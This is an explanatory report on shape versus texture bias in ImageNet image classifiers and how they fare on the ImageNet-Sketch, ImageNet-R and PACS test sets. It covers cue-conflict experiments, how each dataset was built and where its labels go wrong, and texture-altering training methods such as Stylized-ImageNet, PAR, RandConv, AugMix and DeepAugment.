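# Shape bias and how well image classifiers recognise sketches, renditions and cartoons

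## What is shape bias, and why might it help with drawings?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass an image through layers of learned filters. The early layers cover small patches of the image, and later layers cover larger areas. These networks are usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Shape bias measures how often a network classifies an object by its contours rather than its surface when the two point to different classes. People almost always rely on the contours, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly don't. This difference is a plausible reason why the networks do so badly on drawings.

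ImageNet classifiers do very badly on sketches. *On the Performance of GoogLeNet and AlexNet Applied to Sketches* (Ballester and Araujo, 2016) tested two well-known networks on hand-drawn sketches from nine everyday categories, with 80 sketches in each. AlexNet put "safety pin" among its ten most likely labels for 79 of the 80 airplanes, and GoogLeNet did the same with "hook, claw" for all 80. The labels were much the same for horses, frogs and trucks, presumably because a safety pin is also a thin dark line on a plain background. On average, AlexNet ranked the correct label for a horse about 724th out of 1,000. It did best on birds, at about 27th, but ImageNet has 60 bird classes and any of them counted as correct.

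By contrast, people identify objects in simple line drawings about as quickly and accurately as in photographs, according to *From photos to sketches*, and they may not need to learn how. The classic evidence is Hochberg and Brooks's study of a single child, *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*. According to *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox of psychological tests for networks, the study found that a child with no previous exposure to line drawings could readily identify them. Although that study tested only one child, later work with more children suggests the same. *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* reports that three-year-olds could identify objects from sparse displays that lasted a tenth of a second.

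### Texture, silhouette and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) defines texture as an image region whose local statistics are the same throughout. Fur, skin and brickwork fit this definition, as does a photograph packed with bottles, though a single bottle does not. The paper defines a silhouette as an object's two-dimensional outline, and shape as all the contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette, such as the edge of a foreleg where it crosses the body. A typical line drawing keeps much of the shape in this sense and little or none of the texture.

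A simple way to test whether a network uses shape is to remove the texture from its images. Geirhos and colleagues took 160 colour photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten in each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. They filled in each object with black to make a silhouette, and separately ran an edge-detection algorithm on the photographs to make something close to a line drawing. Four ImageNet networks recognised almost all the original photographs, but they did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was wider on the edge images.

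The authors warn against concluding that the missing texture caused this failure. Networks tend to perform poorly after any large change in image statistics, and a black-and-white edge map differs from a photograph in many ways besides its lack of texture. The failure could come from the missing texture, from the image being unfamiliar, or from both.

Another set of experiments from the same period suggests that the warning matters. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, gave 40 outline drawings to AlexNet and to a deeper network, VGG-19. Neither network's first choice was correct for any of the drawings, and VGG-19 had the right label among its top five for only two. With 40 black silhouettes on white, VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for 20. When the same silhouettes were shown in white on black, that number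 fell to seven. Reversing the colours doesn't change the shape, so the drop can't be explained by a loss of contour.

### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted images with roughly natural statistics whose shape and texture came from different categories. They collected 48 texture photographs, three per category, to go with the 160 object photographs, and kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly. They then applied style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one image with the colours and textures of another while keeping its layout. Combining a cat photograph with elephant skin, for example, produces a cat with elephant hide, which is called a cue-conflict image. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images that paired a category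 with itself, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture, because these contained no conflict.

Ten of the 97 participants in the paper's nine experiments took part in this one. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and the viewer then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture and stated that no answer was right or wrong. The networks classified the same images, with their 1,000 ImageNet classes mapped onto the 16 categories.

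The score is a share of answers:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

Suppose a network classifies 100 cue-conflict images and gives the shape's class for 20, the texture's class for 60, and some other class for the remaining 20. Its shape bias is 20 / (20 + 60), or 25%, because the calculation excludes answers that match neither cue. A much worse network, with six shape answers, two texture answers and 92 that match neither, would have a shape bias of 75%.

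People chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either cue. The networks mostly went the other way:

| Observer | Shape bias |
| --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Ten other people who were told to ignore the shape and click on the texture still showed a substantial shape bias. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested children on 240 of the same images and found that their shape bias was already 0.88 at ages four to six.

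The figures for networks are less certain, because they depend on how the images are made. As a control, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of a silhouette, with no style transfer, and found a less pronounced texture bias. Baker and colleagues ran a similar test on VGG-19 with 40 images. The network gave the texture's class the higher probability in 23 of them and the shape's class in 17. Shape came out ahead for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only three of the 20 animals. Later critics object, for example in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), that the texture component of a cue-conflict image also carries colour and bits of contour. The gap between people and ImageNet networks is so large that it probably isn't just a product of how the images were made, but a figure such as 22.1% applies only to the set of images used to measure it.

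### Stylized-ImageNet

The simplest explanation for why networks trained on photographs rely on texture is that texture is enough for the task. Geirhos and colleagues point to BagNets, networks that classify an image from small patches without using how those patches are arranged. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels has the right ImageNet class among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time. If a network can do that well from small patches alone, training puts little pressure on it to learn overall shape.

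To make texture useless for predicting the class, they built Stylized-ImageNet (SIN), a copy of ImageNet in which style transfer replaces each picture's texture with that of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The lemur picture, for example, keeps its layout and label but takes on the brushwork of an unrelated painting. They used a faster style-transfer method than for the cue-conflict images, partly so that a network trained on SIN would not be tested on images made with the same algorithm.

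The BagNet results confirm that the method worked. The 9-by-9 version drops from 70.0% on ImageNet to 10.0% on SIN, while an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on SIN still reaches 79.0% there. ResNet-50 also transfers better from SIN to ImageNet than the other way round. It scores 16.4% on SIN when trained on ImageNet, and 82.6% on ImageNet when trained on SIN (all figures are top-five accuracy). The 82.6% slightly overstates the benefit of SIN, because the SIN training started from a network already trained on ordinary ImageNet.

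Training on SIN raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The architecture was the same, so the texture bias came from the training data and not from the design of the network. The cost was accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the share of first guesses that were right (top-1 accuracy) fell by 16 points. Mixing the two training sets recovered most of that:

| ResNet-50 trained on | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Object detection score, Pascal VOC |
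| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 70.7 |
| SIN | 60.18% | 70.6 |
| SIN and ImageNet together | 74.59% | 74.0 |
| SIN and ImageNet together, then ImageNet alone | 76.72% | 75.1 |

The last column is for object detection, which means finding objects in a scene and drawing boxes around them. Geirhos and colleagues looked for benefits in this task and in recognising distorted photographs, such as those with noise, low contrast or simulated fog. They did not use the sketch, rendition and cartoon test sets covered in the rest of this report. Even on the tasks they did use, shape bias and performance are only loosely linked. The network with the 81% shape bias beat the ordinary one on almost all of the laboratory distortions, but it was no better at object detection. On ImageNet-C, a standard collection of 15 kinds of image corruption, its average error was slightly worse than the ordinary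 network's, at 77.3 against 76.7. The network trained on both sets had an average error of 69.3.

### From shape bias to drawings

Drawings keep an object's shape but drop or change its texture. A network that relies more on shape and less on texture should therefore lose less accuracy when it is tested on drawings instead of photographs.

A smaller drop in accuracy from photographs to drawings doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on drawings. A network that starts at 60% on photographs can lose fewer points on sketches than one that starts at 76% and still name fewer sketches correctly. Anyone who wants a classifier for drawings cares about accuracy on drawings, but the argument for shape bias, as stated, supports only the smaller drop.

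It also depends on premises that people rarely state. One is that a network with a high shape bias is good at recognising shapes. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either shape or texture, so it can be high in a network that recognises few shapes, like the one with 92 misses above. Real networks show a milder version of this. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* describes a test of five leading networks on images where the only shape information was the outer contour. The networks gave the shape's class in 35% of trials and the texture's class in 27%, so their shape bias was about 56% even though they missed the shape in most trials. People, who were told to name the shape, managed 87%.

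It also matters what sort of shape the network picks up. Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly and rearranged their parts, so that the camel, for example, lost its overall outline but kept most of its local curves. The network still had the right label in its top five for five of the six. People, given one second, got 23% of the scrambled silhouettes right. When the researchers instead kept the overall form and made the contour jagged, the network failed to recognise the objects, but people had no difficulty. If this generalises beyond six images, ImageNet networks learn local curves and corners, which are what a sketch artist simplifies or gets wrong. Training on SIN may change this, but a higher score on the cue-conflict test wouldn't be enough to show that it had.

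The argument also assumes that drawn shape resembles photographed shape, which is true to a human eye but less clear in pixels. The edge of a photographed horse is a border between two different surfaces, horse and field, while the edge of a drawn horse is a thin dark stroke with white paper on both sides. Baker and colleagues suggest that a network may treat the stroke itself as the object, which would explain the hooks and safety pins. When they traced the outlines of their 40 silhouettes, the networks recognised three, although the bounding contours were unchanged and VGG-19 had recognised 20 of the silhouettes. So a network could rely entirely on shape as it appears in photographs and still fail on line drawings. The problem should be smaller for paintings and shaded cartoons, where objects have filled-in surfaces.

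Finally, the argument assumes that whatever raised the shape bias changed nothing else that matters for drawings, but training on SIN clearly changes other things. Blur was the only laboratory distortion on which the SIN network did worse than the ordinary one, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings may have filled the training set with fine detail and led the network to depend on sharp edges. That dependence might well help with ink drawings, whether or not the network has learned more about the shape of a horse. SIN also exposes the network to many unnatural colours and to the surface textures of tens of thousands of paintings, so a painting in the test set is less unfamiliar to it than to a network trained only on photographs. If the SIN network then does better on art, its shape bias, its familiarity with brushwork, or both could be the reason.

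## What do the sketch, rendition and cartoon test sets keep and remove?

Researchers usually measure accuracy on drawings with ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R or PACS. A gain on any of these sets doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier uses shape more, because drawings differ from photographs in colour, background and proportions as well as texture. The three sets also don't all change the same things.

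### ImageNet-Sketch

In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) wanted a set of drawings with the same classes and size as ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 photographs used to report ImageNet accuracy. The earlier sketch collections they cite covered at most 345 classes. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names, limited the results to black and white, and took 100 images per class. They then deleted by hand any images that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. If a class had fewer than 50 images left, they added flipped and rotated copies.

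The paper gives the total as 50,000 images, but the set in circulation has 50,889, according to *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025). Some of these are mirrored copies, so there are fewer distinct drawings. The copies are in the classes for which sketches were hardest to find, and a network that recognises a drawing will usually recognise its mirror image too, so the scores for those classes rest on the least evidence.

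When Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) reused the drawings for *The Many Faces of Robustness*, they left out the mirrored duplicates, some completely black images, and the whole "pirate ship" class, which they describe as incorrectly collected.

ImageNet-Sketch includes some natural images, mostly photographs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 1,000 of its images by hand and counted 937 renditions, 49 natural images and 14 that they couldn't place. If an ordinary ResNet-50 classified the natural images as accurately as ImageNet photographs (about 76%), they would add almost four points to its ImageNet-Sketch score. That is probably an upper limit, since the network learned from colour photographs, but it isn't negligible on a test where AlexNet scored only 12.0% in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

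The number of wrong labels among the sketches is harder to estimate. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated ImageNet's validation photographs in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. That figure doesn't apply to the sketches, which are different images with their own labels. But the sketches use ImageNet's class list, and Volkov and colleagues point out that neither ImageNet-Sketch nor ImageNet-R re-examined it. The list includes near-synonyms, overlapping classes and names that don't match the photographs filed under them. Mismatched names are a particular problem for a test set built by searching for class names, because the search will return drawings of something other than what ImageNet's photographs show, and a network that learned the class from the photographs will get them wrong.

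*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) comes closest to a direct count of wrong labels, but its sample is unrepresentative. Its sketches come from ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, failed to classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. A single annotator judged 34% of the sampled sketches to be mislabelled, excluding those too unclear to decide. Images that networks fail on tend to be mislabelled more often than others. On ImageNet's own validation set, Guo found wrong labels on 11.1% of all images and on 61% of those that 66 different networks all got wrong. The error rate for ImageNet-Sketch as a whole is therefore unknown, though it is probably well below 34%.

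Wrong labels matter less for comparing methods than for measuring accuracy, because they lower every network's score. When Guo corrected the labels in ImageNet-Hard, accuracies changed much more than rankings did.

Even with perfect labels, classifiers are unlikely to score near 100% on the sketch set. "Red wine" is one of its 1,000 classes, but every picture is supposed to be black and white. Norfolk terriers and Norwich terriers are also separate classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought annotators would struggle to tell renditions of the two apart.

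### ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions) from the kinds of picture that ImageNet was meant to exclude. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos, sculptures and embroidery.

Most ImageNet-R pictures come from Flickr, where the researchers searched for class names combined with styles, such as "lighthouse cartoon". Amazon Mechanical Turk workers picked out the pictures that were renditions of the class. Graduate students then checked that each one had the correct label and showed only one of the classes. ImageNet-Sketch had fewer rounds of checking.

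In choosing the 200 classes for ImageNet-R, the researchers dropped those such as "triceratops", for which ImageNet already contains many renditions, and favoured classes that artists often depict (strawberries rather than radiators). They also avoided classes that are easy to confuse, so that mistakes would be obvious. These choices made the 200 classes much easier than the full 1,000. ResNet-50 gets 7.9% of the photographs in these classes wrong, compared with about 24% across all of ImageNet, so scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are not directly comparable.

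ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are not independent, because ImageNet-R includes line drawings taken from ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 sketches per class and ImageNet-R covers 200 classes, so they could share up to about 10,000 drawings, or a third of ImageNet-R. A method that helps only with line drawings will probably improve both scores, and that shouldn't count as two separate successes.

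Some drawings got into ImageNet despite its rule against them. Using an automatic classifier, Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated that 0.4% to 1.2% of the training images are renditions, or roughly 5,000 to 15,000 pictures. To check whether this matters, they trained some ResNet-50s on ImageNet images that the classifier judged to be natural, and others on random ImageNet subsets of similar size. They found no significant difference on any of their test sets, including the two made of drawings. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are therefore a fair test of how a network trained only on ImageNet handles pictures unlike those in training, but this can't be assumed for networks trained on images from the wider web.

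Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 1,000 ImageNet-R images by hand and found 859 renditions, 22 natural images and 119 ambiguous cases. They counted an image as natural if it preserved fine-grained texture, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. The ambiguous cases include tattoos with much of the hand or back in view and sculptures with real objects around them.

This definition affects their cleaned test sets, which keep only pictures that their classifier was very confident about. The cleaned ImageNet-Sketch has 34,564 images and the cleaned ImageNet-R has 15,847, about half the original. Embroidery and plush toys have plenty of fine-grained texture, so the cleaned ImageNet-R probably has a larger share of drawings and flat graphics than the original. If so, it is closer to a test of recognition without texture, and scores on the two versions can differ for that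 reason alone.

### PACS

PACS is older and much smaller. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, assembled 9,991 images in four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Each domain has the same seven classes, which are dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. That makes about 360 images per class in each domain on average. The images come from several places:

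| Domain | Sources |
| --- | --- |
| Photo | Caltech256, Sketchy, Google Images |
| Art painting | Google Images |
| Cartoon | Google Images |
| Sketch | Sketchy, TU-Berlin |

PACS was designed to be a harder test than the existing benchmarks, in which every domain consisted of photographs. The measure of difficulty was how much worse a network did on a domain when it was trained on the other domains instead of that one. The average drop was 20.2 points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS, a benchmark made up of four photograph collections.

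PACS has only seven classes, so random guessing gets about 14% right, compared with 0.5% for 200 classes and 0.1% for 1,000. The classes also look very different. A rough outline is enough to tell a giraffe from a guitar, and no picture has to be sorted by breed. PACS can therefore show whether a network makes some use of overall shape, but it is a weak test of whether the network can use shape for finer distinctions.

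Li and colleagues used a leave-one-out protocol, training each network on three PACS domains and testing it on the fourth. A network tested on PACS sketches has therefore already trained on cartoons and paintings of the same seven classes. This makes the task easier than ImageNet-Sketch is for an ImageNet classifier, which has trained on almost no drawings. The single-source protocol, which trains only on photographs, is much closer to the ImageNet-Sketch test.

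Of the four PACS domains, Li and colleagues' plain AlexNet baseline scored lowest on sketches, at 54%, compared with 63% on both paintings and cartoons and 88% on photographs. Missing colour may explain this as well as missing texture, since Wang and colleagues note that sketch is the only PACS domain without colour. A network trained on the other three can learn to rely on colour, which is then absent at test time. They add that one competing method converted parts of its training images to greyscale, which could have helped it on sketches. A method can therefore improve accuracy on sketches by making a network rely less on colour, even if the network doesn't rely more on shape.

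### Which cues survive

A typical picture of each kind compares with a photograph roughly as follows, though individual pictures vary a lot:

| Kind of picture | Outline | Inner contours | Colour | Texture | Proportions | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sketch | Kept, as a line | Partly kept | Removed | Mostly removed | Roughly kept | Usually blank |
| Painting | Kept | Kept | Kept or altered | Replaced by brushwork | Mostly kept | Usually painted in |
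| Cartoon | Simplified | Few and bold | Flat, sometimes arbitrary | Mostly removed | Exaggerated | Simplified or blank |
| Toy or plush object | Simplified | Simplified | Often changed | Replaced by plastic or fabric | Often exaggerated | Often a real scene |
| Embroidery | Simplified | Simplified | Limited by the thread | Replaced by stitching | Varies | Cloth |
| Tattoo | Kept, often as a line | Partly kept | Often reduced | Skin shows through | Varies | Skin |

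The usual argument for shape bias assumes a picture that keeps the silhouette and loses the texture. Sketches come closest to this, but they can keep some texture, because people who draw animals often draw the fur. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* therefore goes too far in describing ImageNet-Sketch as "void of color and texture". Wang and colleagues report that AlexNet labelled a sketch of an Afghan hound as a mop with 74% confidence, probably because the texture of the drawn fur looked like the head of a mop.

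Other mistakes in the same experiment are unrelated to texture. AlexNet labelled a stethoscope as a hook and a tricycle as a safety pin, and Ballester and Araujo had found the same kinds of mistake on their sketches. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network used only one curved part of the drawing, so reducing its reliance on texture might not prevent these mistakes.

The two sets of sketches also differ. ImageNet-Sketch was collected through a web search, so it is likely to include polished and shaded drawings. The PACS sketches come from research collections of people's drawings, one of which was introduced in *The Sketchy Database: Learning to Retrieve Badly Drawn Bunnies*. Proportions are presumably less reliable in the PACS sketches, although this may not matter much with seven classes.

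In paintings, the object usually keeps its shape but takes on the texture of brushwork, which may lead a classifier to the wrong class. Ignoring texture should therefore help, perhaps more than on sketches, which have less texture to mislead the classifier. Relying on shape may help less with cartoons, because they can distort it. A cartoon elephant may have a head as large as its body, so a network that has learned the exact outline of real elephants could do worse than one that relies on the trunk.

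Toys and embroidery fit the argument least well. They have strong textures of their own, and their shapes are simplified or exaggerated. Many are photographed in real rooms, so the images have the lighting and background of ordinary photographs.

Missing backgrounds can help explain why classifiers score poorly on drawings. Wang and colleagues give the example of sea turtles, which people mostly photograph in the sea, and tortoises, which they photograph on land. A network can use the water to tell them apart. A pencil drawing on white paper removes both the water and the texture of the shell, so we can't tell from the drop in accuracy which of the two the network relied on.

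The overall ImageNet-R score is hard to interpret because it averages over every kind of rendition. If a method gains five points, the gain could come from paintings, line drawings, toys or a mix, and only some of these would support an explanation based on shape. Results broken down by style are more useful, and PACS has this advantage because researchers normally report its domains separately.

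### The raw score and the gap

There are two ways to report how well a network copes with renditions. One is its error on the renditions themselves. The other is the generalization gap, which is how much higher that error is than the error on ordinary photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues report both for a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It gets 7.9% of the photographs wrong and 63.9% of the renditions:

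$$\text{gap} = 63.9 - 7.9 = 56.0 \text{ points}$$

The network's accuracy falls 56 points, from 92.1% on photographs to 36.1% on renditions of the same 200 classes. The classes have to match because the full set of 1,000 includes harder ones. The error on photographs from the full set is about 24%, so using it as the baseline would shrink the gap to 40 points.

The gap by itself can be misleading, because it can shrink when a network gets worse at photographs. A network that guessed at random among the 200 classes would have an error of 99.5% on both sets and no gap. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes designed to fool it, reduced the gap from 56.0 to 43.5 points. Error rose on both sets, but more on photographs (from 7.9% to 25.1%) than on renditions (from 63.9% to 68.6%).

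A network's error on renditions can fall just because the network has become better at classifying images in general. For example, adding a self-attention module called CBAM, which helps a network relate distant parts of an image, lowered the error on renditions from 63.9% to 63.2%. But it lowered the error on photographs slightly more, from 7.9% to 7.0%, so the gap between the two grew from 56.0 to 56.2 points, with no sign of any particular improvement on renditions.

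The gap between the error on drawings and the error on photographs tests the shape argument more directly, because the argument predicts only that this gap will shrink. But a method that makes networks better at drawings in particular should lower the error on drawings, and by more than it lowers the error on photographs.

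## Does training on images with altered textures improve accuracy on sketches and renditions?

Training on images with altered textures improves accuracy on sketches and renditions, though not by much. Researchers have found several ways to make texture a poor clue to an image's class during training, without adding any photographs to ImageNet. Most of these methods raise accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R by one to eleven percentage points. Some reduce accuracy on photographs, and with all of them, networks still recognise drawings far less accurately than photographs.

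### Penalizing small patches

Wang and colleagues published ImageNet-Sketch together with a training method called patch-wise adversarial regularization (PAR). PAR is designed to stop the network from using clues that fit inside a small patch, such as fur or water, so that the network has to combine information from different parts of the image. It does this without altering the images.

The early layers of a convolutional network turn an image into a grid of outputs, each describing one small patch (11 by 11 pixels in AlexNet's first layer). PAR attaches a second, much smaller classifier to this grid, which predicts the image's class from one grid position at a time, using the same weights at every position. As this classifier trains, the early layers learn to produce outputs that make its predictions fail, while the network as a whole still learns to classify the image correctly.

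In symbols, let $g$ be the early layers, $f$ the rest of the network and $h$ the side classifier. For an image $x$ with label $y$, let $\ell$ be the usual classification loss, which is high when a prediction is wrong, and let $n$ be the number of grid positions. The main network minimises

$$\ell(f(g(x)), y) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(g(x)_i), y)$$

and the side classifier minimises

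$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(g(x)_i), y)$$

The same sum appears in both losses with opposite signs, so the early layers' loss penalises anything that helps the side classifier. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to classifying the whole image correctly.

Wang and colleagues took an AlexNet already trained on ImageNet and trained it with PAR for another five passes through the same photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 12.04% to 13.06%.

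The two networks differ more than that one-point gap suggests. Both classified the same 5,025 sketches correctly, but AlexNet alone was right on another 1,098 and the PAR network alone on another 1,617. PAR therefore lost about 18% of the sketches that AlexNet had recognised and gained about one and a half times as many new ones. The totals are 6,123 for AlexNet and 6,642 for PAR, or 12.03% and 13.05% of the 50,889 images in the circulated set, which almost exactly match the published scores.

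If each of those 2,715 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would almost never happen, so the gain isn't an accident of which sketches are in the test set. But a second training run might give a larger or smaller gain. And because the comparison is with the original AlexNet, some of the gain could come from the five extra passes rather than the penalty.

Wang and colleagues examined some of the images on which the networks disagreed. PAR corrected AlexNet's mistakes on the stethoscope, tricycle and Afghan hound mentioned earlier, but it also made new ones. It labelled three keyboards as crossword puzzles, and two of them had missing keys, which made them look like a crossword grid. These mistakes fit the idea that the PAR network relies more on layout, but they are a handful of examples picked from thousands.

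Tougher versions of the penalty didn't improve accuracy. A more powerful side classifier scored 12.87%, one that looked at larger patches scored 12.73%, and one attached to the second layer instead of the first scored 12.66%, all slightly below plain PAR. Adding extra data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, raised PAR's accuracy to 14.94%. This gain was almost twice as large as the gain from PAR itself.

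### Random convolutions

In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced RandConv, which passes each training image through a filter made of random numbers that are redrawn every time. The simplest filter covers a single pixel. It replaces the pixel's red, green and blue values with weighted sums of all three, using different random weights for each sum. A brown horse on green grass might become a purple horse on orange grass. Larger filters also mix in neighbouring pixels, which scrambles any detail smaller than the filter.

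For each training image, RandConv does the following:

1. It picks a filter width $k$ of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels at random.
2. It draws the filter's weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/(3k^2)$, which keeps the overall contrast of the output close to that of the input.
3. It applies the filter to get a new colour image.
4. In the replacement version, the network trains on this new image half of the time and on the original otherwise. In the mixing version, it always trains on a blend of the two, in random proportions.

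RandConv also uses a consistency loss. The network classifies three differently filtered versions of the same picture, and the loss penalises differences between the three sets of class probabilities. This pushes the network to ignore whatever the filters changed.

Contours mostly survive because the filter treats similar patches in similar ways. Two patches of the horse's flank that looked alike before filtering still do afterwards, while the grass next to them usually still looks different from them. Xu and colleagues prove a version of this, but their guarantee is loose enough that the filter could stretch some differences between patches hundreds of times as much as others. In a simulation on real images, the amount of stretching varied only about fivefold across the middle 80% of pairs, so most contours stay visible and some fade.

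It is less clear that RandConv removes texture in the sense used here. Xu and colleagues count colour as part of texture, and colour is what the filters change most. Even the widest filter covers only 3% of the width of a standard 224-pixel image, so a zebra would keep its stripes, in other colours. In a separate experiment, they trained a small network on plain handwritten digits and tested it on four other collections of digits. Average accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70.6% with the one-pixel filter alone, which only recolours, and to 72.9% with the full mixing version, so most of the benefit there came from random recolouring. Mild changes to brightness, contrast and saturation gave only 57.0%.

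On sketches, the gains are much larger than PAR's (all figures are top-1 accuracy):

| Network | Training | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | Photographs, same 200 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 10.28% | – | – |
| AlexNet | RandConv, replacement | 18.09% | – | – |
| AlexNet | RandConv, mixing | 16.91% | – | – |
| AlexNet | Stylized-ImageNet | 17.62% | – | – |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 20.23% | 33.06% | 88.15% |
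| ResNet-18 | RandConv, replacement | 28.79% | 37.38% | 83.72% |
| ResNet-18 | RandConv, mixing | 30.70% | 35.75% | 72.7% |

Xu and colleagues trained their ordinary and RandConv AlexNets from scratch, while the PAR and Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) networks started from an AlexNet that had already had ordinary training, which helped them. Comparing RandConv's 18.09% with PAR's 13.06% therefore understates the difference between the methods. It is better to compare each method's gain over its own baseline, which is 7.8 points for RandConv and 1.0 for PAR.

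RandConv and SIN are roughly tied. RandConv's accuracy is half a point higher on first guesses, but SIN's is 0.8 points higher when any of the top five guesses counts. RandConv has the advantage of needing no paintings or style-transfer network.

Both versions of RandConv also raised AlexNet's shape bias, from 25% to 48% with replacement and 55% with mixing, though the mixing version did slightly worse on sketches. (These figures aren't comparable with the 42.9% that Geirhos and colleagues measured for their own AlexNet.)

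With ResNet-18, RandConv raised accuracy on renditions but lowered it on photographs. The replacement version gained 4.3 points on ImageNet-R and lost 4.4 on photographs of the same classes. The mixing version gained 2.7 points on ImageNet-R and lost more than 15 on photographs. That larger loss is hard to explain, because Xu and colleagues introduced mixing partly to protect accuracy on images like those in training. The mixing version has by far the smallest generalization gap, at 37 points compared with 55 for ordinary training, but about 85% of that reduction comes from lower accuracy on photographs.

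RandConv seems to help mainly with line drawings. It improved accuracy less on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-Sketch, and much of the ImageNet-R gain could come from the line drawings that the two sets share, which are up to a third of ImageNet-R. If accuracy on these drawings rose by 8.6 points, as it did on ImageNet-Sketch with replacement, they would account for up to 2.9 of the 4.3 points gained on ImageNet-R. For mixing, the same calculation gives up to 3.5 points, more than the whole gain, so accuracy on the paintings, toys and other renditions might have fallen slightly. These estimates are rough because the drawings in ImageNet-R cover easier classes.

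### Style transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment

Hendrycks and colleagues compared how four kinds of augmentation affected ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R. One was style transfer from artworks, the technique behind Stylized-ImageNet. The simplest was speckle noise, which makes each pixel randomly brighter or darker in proportion to its value.

AugMix, introduced by Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), runs a photograph through three separate chains of one to three simple operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it sideways or posterizing it (reducing the number of colour levels). It then averages the three results with random weights and blends that average with the original photograph, again with a random weight. Blending lets the images vary a lot while keeping the object recognisable.

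AugMix has a consistency loss too, which RandConv later borrowed. The network classifies the original photograph and two AugMix versions of it, giving three sets of class probabilities, $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. If $M$ is their average, the full loss is

$$\ell(p_0, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,M)\big)$$

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the network gives "goldfish" 90% on the original and 30% on the altered copies, the second part of the loss is large. If it gives the same answer with the same confidence each time, the second part is zero.

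Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment alongside ImageNet-R. It passes each photograph through two networks that output images, one built to compress images and the other to sharpen low-resolution ones. During each pass, DeepAugment randomly sets some of the network's weights to zero, flips their signs or otherwise disrupts the calculation. The resulting picture shows the same object with strange colours, smears and surface patterns. The classifier trains on each original photograph and two distorted copies, one from each network.

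The table gives error rates, so lower is better:

| ResNet-50 trained with | Photographs, all 1,000 classes | Photographs, 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs | 23.9% | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2% | 8.1% | 62.1% | 54.0 |
| Style transfer | 25.4% | 8.9% | 58.5% | 49.6 |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 |
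| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |

Style transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment each lower the error on renditions by between five and just over six percentage points, while speckle noise lowers it by less than two. AugMix and DeepAugment also lower the error on photographs, by a much smaller amount, but style transfer raises it.

DeepAugment alone removes 6.1 points of error and AugMix alone removes 5.0. Together they remove 10.7, nearly the sum, which suggests that they mostly fix different mistakes. A network trained with both is about as accurate on photographs as the ordinary one.

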